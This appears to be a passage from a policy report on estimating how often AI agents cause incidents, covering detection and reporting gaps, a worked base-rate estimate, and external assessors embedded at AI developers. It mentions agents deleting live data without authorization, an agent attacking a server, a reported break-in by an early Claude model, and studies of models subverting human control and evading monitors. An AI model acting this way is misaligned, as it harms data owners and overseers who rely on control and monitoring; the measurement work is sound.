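Incidents involving AI agents are much harder to detect than car crashes. A crash happens in one place, usually causes visible damage, and often involves another person who knows about it at once. An agent can copy a file without altering it, and the file's owner, who may be in another country, may never find out. Even an owner who notices may be unable to tell whose agent was responsible, whereas a car can be traced by its license plate. NHTSA can send its order to about 106 known companies, but no regulator has a list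 of everyone running an open-weight model.

Miles driven also vary, though far less than agent runs do. Waymo's benchmark injury crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human rates by where its cars drive. Agent runs range from looking up an address to attacking a server for 34 hours.

Many agent incidents may resemble a driverless car that stops in traffic and stays there more than they resemble a crash. In 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority said that reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, since most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people were around to see them, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911. The DMV knew about such stops only from social media and the news. California didn't require companies to report them until new rules in April 2026, eight years after it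 first allowed driverless testing.

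## Combining sources into a base rate, and the data required

Outsiders have no figures for AI agents in ordinary business use comparable to Waymo's crash and mileage data, so they have to estimate a rate by combining methods that each cover only some of the steps between an incident and a public record of it. In the table, "usual error" means whether a method tends to overestimate or underestimate the number of incidents.

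| Method | What it measures | What it cannot see | Usual error | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for late discovery | Incidents that will become public later | Incidents that never become public | Too low, but far too high after a mass search of old logs | Dates of occurrence and disclosure for several quarters |
| Random log audit | The base rate, and the detection probability if compared with what staff noticed | Runs without logs, and harm that leaves no trace in a log | Too low | A random sample of runs, with planted cases |
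| Capture-recapture | Incidents missing from every list that had some chance of being on one | Incidents that no list could include | Usually too low | Matched records from at least two lists, one of them preferably a random sample |
| Direct survey | Noticed incidents, and the reporting probability | Unnoticed incidents | Too low if companies hide or forget incidents, too high if definitions are loose | A random sample with several hundred agent users |
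| Randomized response | Noticed incidents that companies conceal | Unnoticed incidents | Too high with careless answers, too low with frightened ones | About 1,000 heavy users, and anchor questions |
| New reporting law | The reporting probability before the law | Incidents that companies still don't report | Too low | Reports before and after, and a comparison group |
| Sudden scrutiny | The normal detection probability | Incidents that the scrutiny also misses | Too low | Two similar groups, only one under scrutiny |

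Most of the methods tend to undercount incidents, and only the log audit and sudden scrutiny can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. An analyst who can audit a random sample of the relevant runs should start with that, while others have to start from a public count and divide it by the estimated fraction of incidents that get through each step between occurring and becoming public.

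### A worked estimate

The example answers the earlier question of how often companies' coding agents deleted or altered live data without authorization during one quarter, counting only runs with permission to change that data. All the inputs are invented.

Mengesha and colleagues give each input a median and an uncertainty factor, u, because the estimate could be wrong by a large multiple. The true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between the median divided by u and the median times u. Within that range it follows a log-normal distribution, so it is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

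| Input | Median | Factor | 95% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents public so far | 12 | 1.8 | 7–22 | 7% |
| Share of eventual disclosures already made | 50% | 1.5 | 33–75% | 3% |
| Detection probability | 40% | 2 | 20–80% | 10% |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 4 | 2.5–40% | 39% |
| Chance of publication | 20% | 2.5 | 8–50% | 17% |
| Exposure | 50 million runs | 3 | 17–150 million | 24% |

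The factor for the first input allows for chance, since a quarter with 12 public incidents could easily have had eight. "Detection" here includes recognizing that an agent was responsible, which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a separate step.

The reporting probability is the hardest to choose because reporting rates vary so much across other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Unlike a pilot, a company whose agent deleted a table has no duty to report it and may prefer to restore the backup quietly, so 10 percent seems a reasonable guess.

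Using the medians, the base rate is:

12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ 50,000,000 = 3,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 6 per 100,000 runs

To find the range, the analyst could set every input to its worst value at once. That gives anything from 0.04 to 970 per 100,000 runs, but six inputs are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A simulation handles this better. For each input, the computer draws a random number Z from a standard bell curve and calculates:

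simulated value = median × e^(Z × ln u ÷ 1.96)

It discards any probability above 100 percent, works out the base rate from the six values and repeats the process, say, 100,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results are the range. When all the inputs are log-normal and independent, a formula gives almost the same answer:

ln(combined factor) = √[sum of (ln u)² over all inputs]

The combined factor here is 9.3, so the base rate is between about 0.65 and 56 per 100,000 runs. The last column of the table shows each input's share of the uncertainty, which is its (ln u)² divided by the sum in the formula.

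The reporting probability contributes the most uncertainty to the estimate. If a good survey cut its uncertainty factor from 4 to 1.5, the estimate's range would narrow to about 1 to 36. Knowing the exact number of runs would instead narrow the range to between 0.9 and 42. Knowing the disclosure delays exactly would barely change it, so an analyst with a small budget should spend almost none of it on the triangle used to estimate those delays.

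An insurer should base its premium on the average of the simulated rates, about 11, rather than the median of 6, because expected claims depend on the average. The average is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail.

The range is also too narrow if errors in the inputs tend to go in the same direction. Someone who is too optimistic about how often companies report incidents may also be too optimistic about how often reports become public. If those two errors were perfectly correlated, the combined factor would rise from 9.3 to about 15. The simulation can include this correlation by using the same Z for both inputs, and the analyst should publish the results with and without it.

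### Estimates that share a blind spot

Suppose three studies of the same quarter estimate 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 incidents. One is a direct survey, one uses randomized response and one compares insurance claims with regulators' files. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, and the analyst treats them as independent and averages them, the uncertainty falls to a factor of about 1.5, giving a range of roughly 800 to 1,800.

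But all three depend on someone at the company having noticed the incident. If companies notice 40 percent of incidents, the true number is about 3,000, far outside the range. More surveys would narrow the range but wouldn't account for the incidents companies missed.

The analyst can average the three studies as estimates of *noticed* incidents, but should then divide the average by the detection probability only once, keeping the full uncertainty about that probability. This gives 3,000 incidents, with a range of about 1,350 to 6,700. Even a hundred more surveys could not reduce the combined uncertainty below a factor of 2, because the detection probability is itself uncertain by a factor of 2.

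Combining the estimate from the public count with a log audit is more legitimate, because the audit has different blind spots. If auditors read 100,000 random runs and found three incidents, the audit alone would give an estimate of 3 per 100,000, with a range of about 0.6 to 9. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives roughly 3.6 per 100,000, with a range of 1.2 to 11. Adding the audit narrows the range from 86-fold to about 10-fold, a larger reduction than refining any single input achieved. The combined estimate still assumes that the audited companies resemble the rest, but companies that keep complete logs may run their agents more carefully.

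### From a rate to a forecast

If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × exposure)

At a rate of 6 incidents per 100,000 runs, a company planning 10,000 runs next quarter can expect 0.6 incidents, so its chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent. The chance is 6 percent at the low end of the range and more than 99 percent at the high end. A forecaster who needs a single number should calculate the chance for every simulated rate and average the results, which gives about 49 percent.

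Repeated mistakes lower this figure. If a faulty agent typically damages data in six runs before someone stops it, the company should expect 0.1 such episodes, and the chance of having any is under 10 percent.

Many forecasting questions are only about whether an incident will become public. This is much easier to predict because the detection and reporting probabilities cancel out as long as neither changes, so the forecaster doesn't need to know them. In the example, 12 incidents are public and another 12 should follow, for a total of 24. An industry with 2 percent of all runs should therefore eventually have about 0.48 public incidents from a similar quarter, and a 38 percent chance of at least one. If the question closes when only half the disclosures have arrived, the chance is 21 percent.

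### How quickly a rate goes out of date

Growth in agent use raises the forecast even if agents behave as before. If the company doubles its runs to 20,000, its chance of an incident rises from 45 to 70 percent. A new model can also change the rate. At 20,000 runs, the chance rises to 91 percent if the new model is twice as error-prone and falls to 45 percent if it is half as error-prone.

Failure rates can change substantially within months. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published tests to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly in conversations about self-harm. Their estimate was about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. Using the spring rate to predict December's failures would have given a number more than seven times too high.

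Reported crashes of autonomous vehicles fell from an estimated 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage more than tripled. At the 2024 rate, companies would have reported about 1,760 crashes in 2025, but they reported 1,021. Part of the fall in the rate may be due to a rise in the federal reporting threshold in June 2025.

An analyst can allow for this by widening the range as the estimate ages. If the true rate could drift by a factor of 1.5 each quarter, the analyst adds (ln 1.5)² to the sum under the square root for each quarter that passes. In the worked estimate, the range starts at a factor of 86 and grows to a factor of 107 after three quarters. A major model release is a better reason to redo the estimate than a fixed date, so each model needs its own rate.

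### When to publish only a minimum, or nothing

The range in the worked example spans a factor of 86, just inside Mengesha and colleagues' limit of 100. If the factor for the reporting probability were 5 instead of 4, the range would span a factor of 115 and the analyst should abstain.

The cutoff is arbitrary, and the right one depends on the decision. A range of 0.65 to 56 incidents per 100,000 runs is too wide for pricing insurance. But it would be enough for a regulator who would act on any rate above one in a million runs, because even the bottom of the range is more than six times that.

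A minimum is the better choice when the incidents are well documented but the hidden links are guesswork. Once someone has checked that each entry is a separate real event, the analyst could report at least 12 incidents, or at least 8 per 100 million runs if there were no more than 150 million runs. In a simulation, the minimum also rules out any draw with fewer incidents than are already on record, though this has no effect here because 12 is so far below 3,000.

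Sometimes even a minimum is too uninformative to be worth turning into a rate. For wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues found about 60,000 searches by US federal agencies over several years and only a few documented wrongful arrests a year. State and local police carry out most such searches, and nobody counts those searches systematically. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend. They also declined to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, partly because attackers don't announce failed attempts. Agents that criminals run on their own computers present the same difficulty.

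It may be possible to publish whether an incident rate is rising or falling even when the rate itself is too uncertain to publish. For autonomous vehicles, a simulation gave a 91 percent probability that crashes per mile were falling while mileage grew. For chatbots and self-harm, where the inputs were much less certain, the equivalent probability was 59 percent, with a 32 percent probability that the data supported no classification. Publishing both chatbot probabilities is more honest than announcing that chatbots became safer.

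### The data that would narrow the range

Six kinds of data would replace most of the guesses in the worked example.

| Data | Who holds it | Likely objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common identifier for each incident | Whoever reports first, then every later recipient | Linking a confidential claim to a public entry would expose the client | A trusted third party matches the identifiers and releases only totals |
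| Dates of occurrence, first signal, recognition, report and publication | Developers, victims, security firms, regulators | The dates could show in court that a company delayed | Legal protection for prompt reports, and publication of average delays only |
| Logs, including a random sample kept for a year or more | Developers, cloud platforms, companies that use agents | Logs contain personal data and trade secrets | Redaction, and review on the holder's own premises |
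| Runs by model, permissions and type of use | Developers know the model, and their customers know the permissions | Volumes reveal sales and computing capacity | Publication in broad bands |
| Random audits, with the share of planted cases that reviewers caught | Auditors and log holders | Cost, and embarrassing results | Shared funding, and results pooled across companies |
| A confidential survey, repeated with the same questions | A national statistics office | Courts might demand the answers | Legal confidentiality, or software that scrambles answers before saving them |

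Developers that object to publishing exposure figures for commercial reasons could publish a range instead, and the estimate would be almost as precise. If a developer reveals only that its runs fell between 32 and 64 million, the geometric midpoint of that range is within a factor of about 1.4 of the true number. In the worked example, using such a range would cut the combined factor from 9.3 to 7.1, and using the exact number would cut it only to 6.9.

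Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with timestamps and anonymized user and session identifiers, and naming the exact model and system version in every incident report. Analysts need the version to calculate a separate rate for each model. They also need to know which tools the agent could use, since an agent without write access can't delete a database. But removing names doesn't make a log safe to send to outsiders, who can suffer breaches too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. It is safer to have auditors examine the logs where they are already stored.

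Matias and Zhang propose that reporting cover the whole supply chain, which would include businesses that deploy agents built on open-weight models. Cloud platforms could also count those agents' runs without reading them.

Current proposals would supply some of the items on this list. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, attributing actions to particular agents more reliably, and piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes standard data fields across industries and a mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. It also suggests collecting some data automatically, which would suit run counts well.

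These proposals concentrate on incidents, and even a perfect collection of incident reports lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* also describes a conflict the proposals leave unresolved, since companies won't volunteer information for learning if the same office can use it to fine them. That is a good reason to give the survey and the exposure figures to a statistics office instead of a regulator. The American aviation regulator already separates its reporting channels, with at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers.

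### What outside assessors can see

In late 2026 the two leading American developers began letting outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced similar but narrower arrangements with METR and three other organizations that study AI behavior, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

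METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to a random audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR sample rollouts (records of a model attempting tasks) and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. With a random sample and some planted cases, it could estimate how often the model misbehaved and how much of that the monitors missed. The result would apply to one training run, not to a customer's coding agent.

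The other agreements also cover training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, including when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce's staff six weeks and a large number of old transcripts, but doesn't let them publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule at Anthropic could have stopped an assessor from reporting the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

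Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to staff also matters for counting incidents. Anthropic's own search in July missed a whole set of transcripts, and an engineer who knew where they were could have quickly pointed an outsider to them.

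Redactions may be a bigger obstacle to a usable rate. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what Anthropic can't share publicly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, which helps readers judge the conclusions but doesn't give them the numbers needed to calculate a rate.

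To support a base rate, an assessor could publish how many runs it sampled, how it chose them, how many incidents it confirmed and what share of planted cases it caught. Publishing this information would not reveal how many runs the company has or how it trains its models. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A future version of AEF-1 could require assessors to publish all four items.
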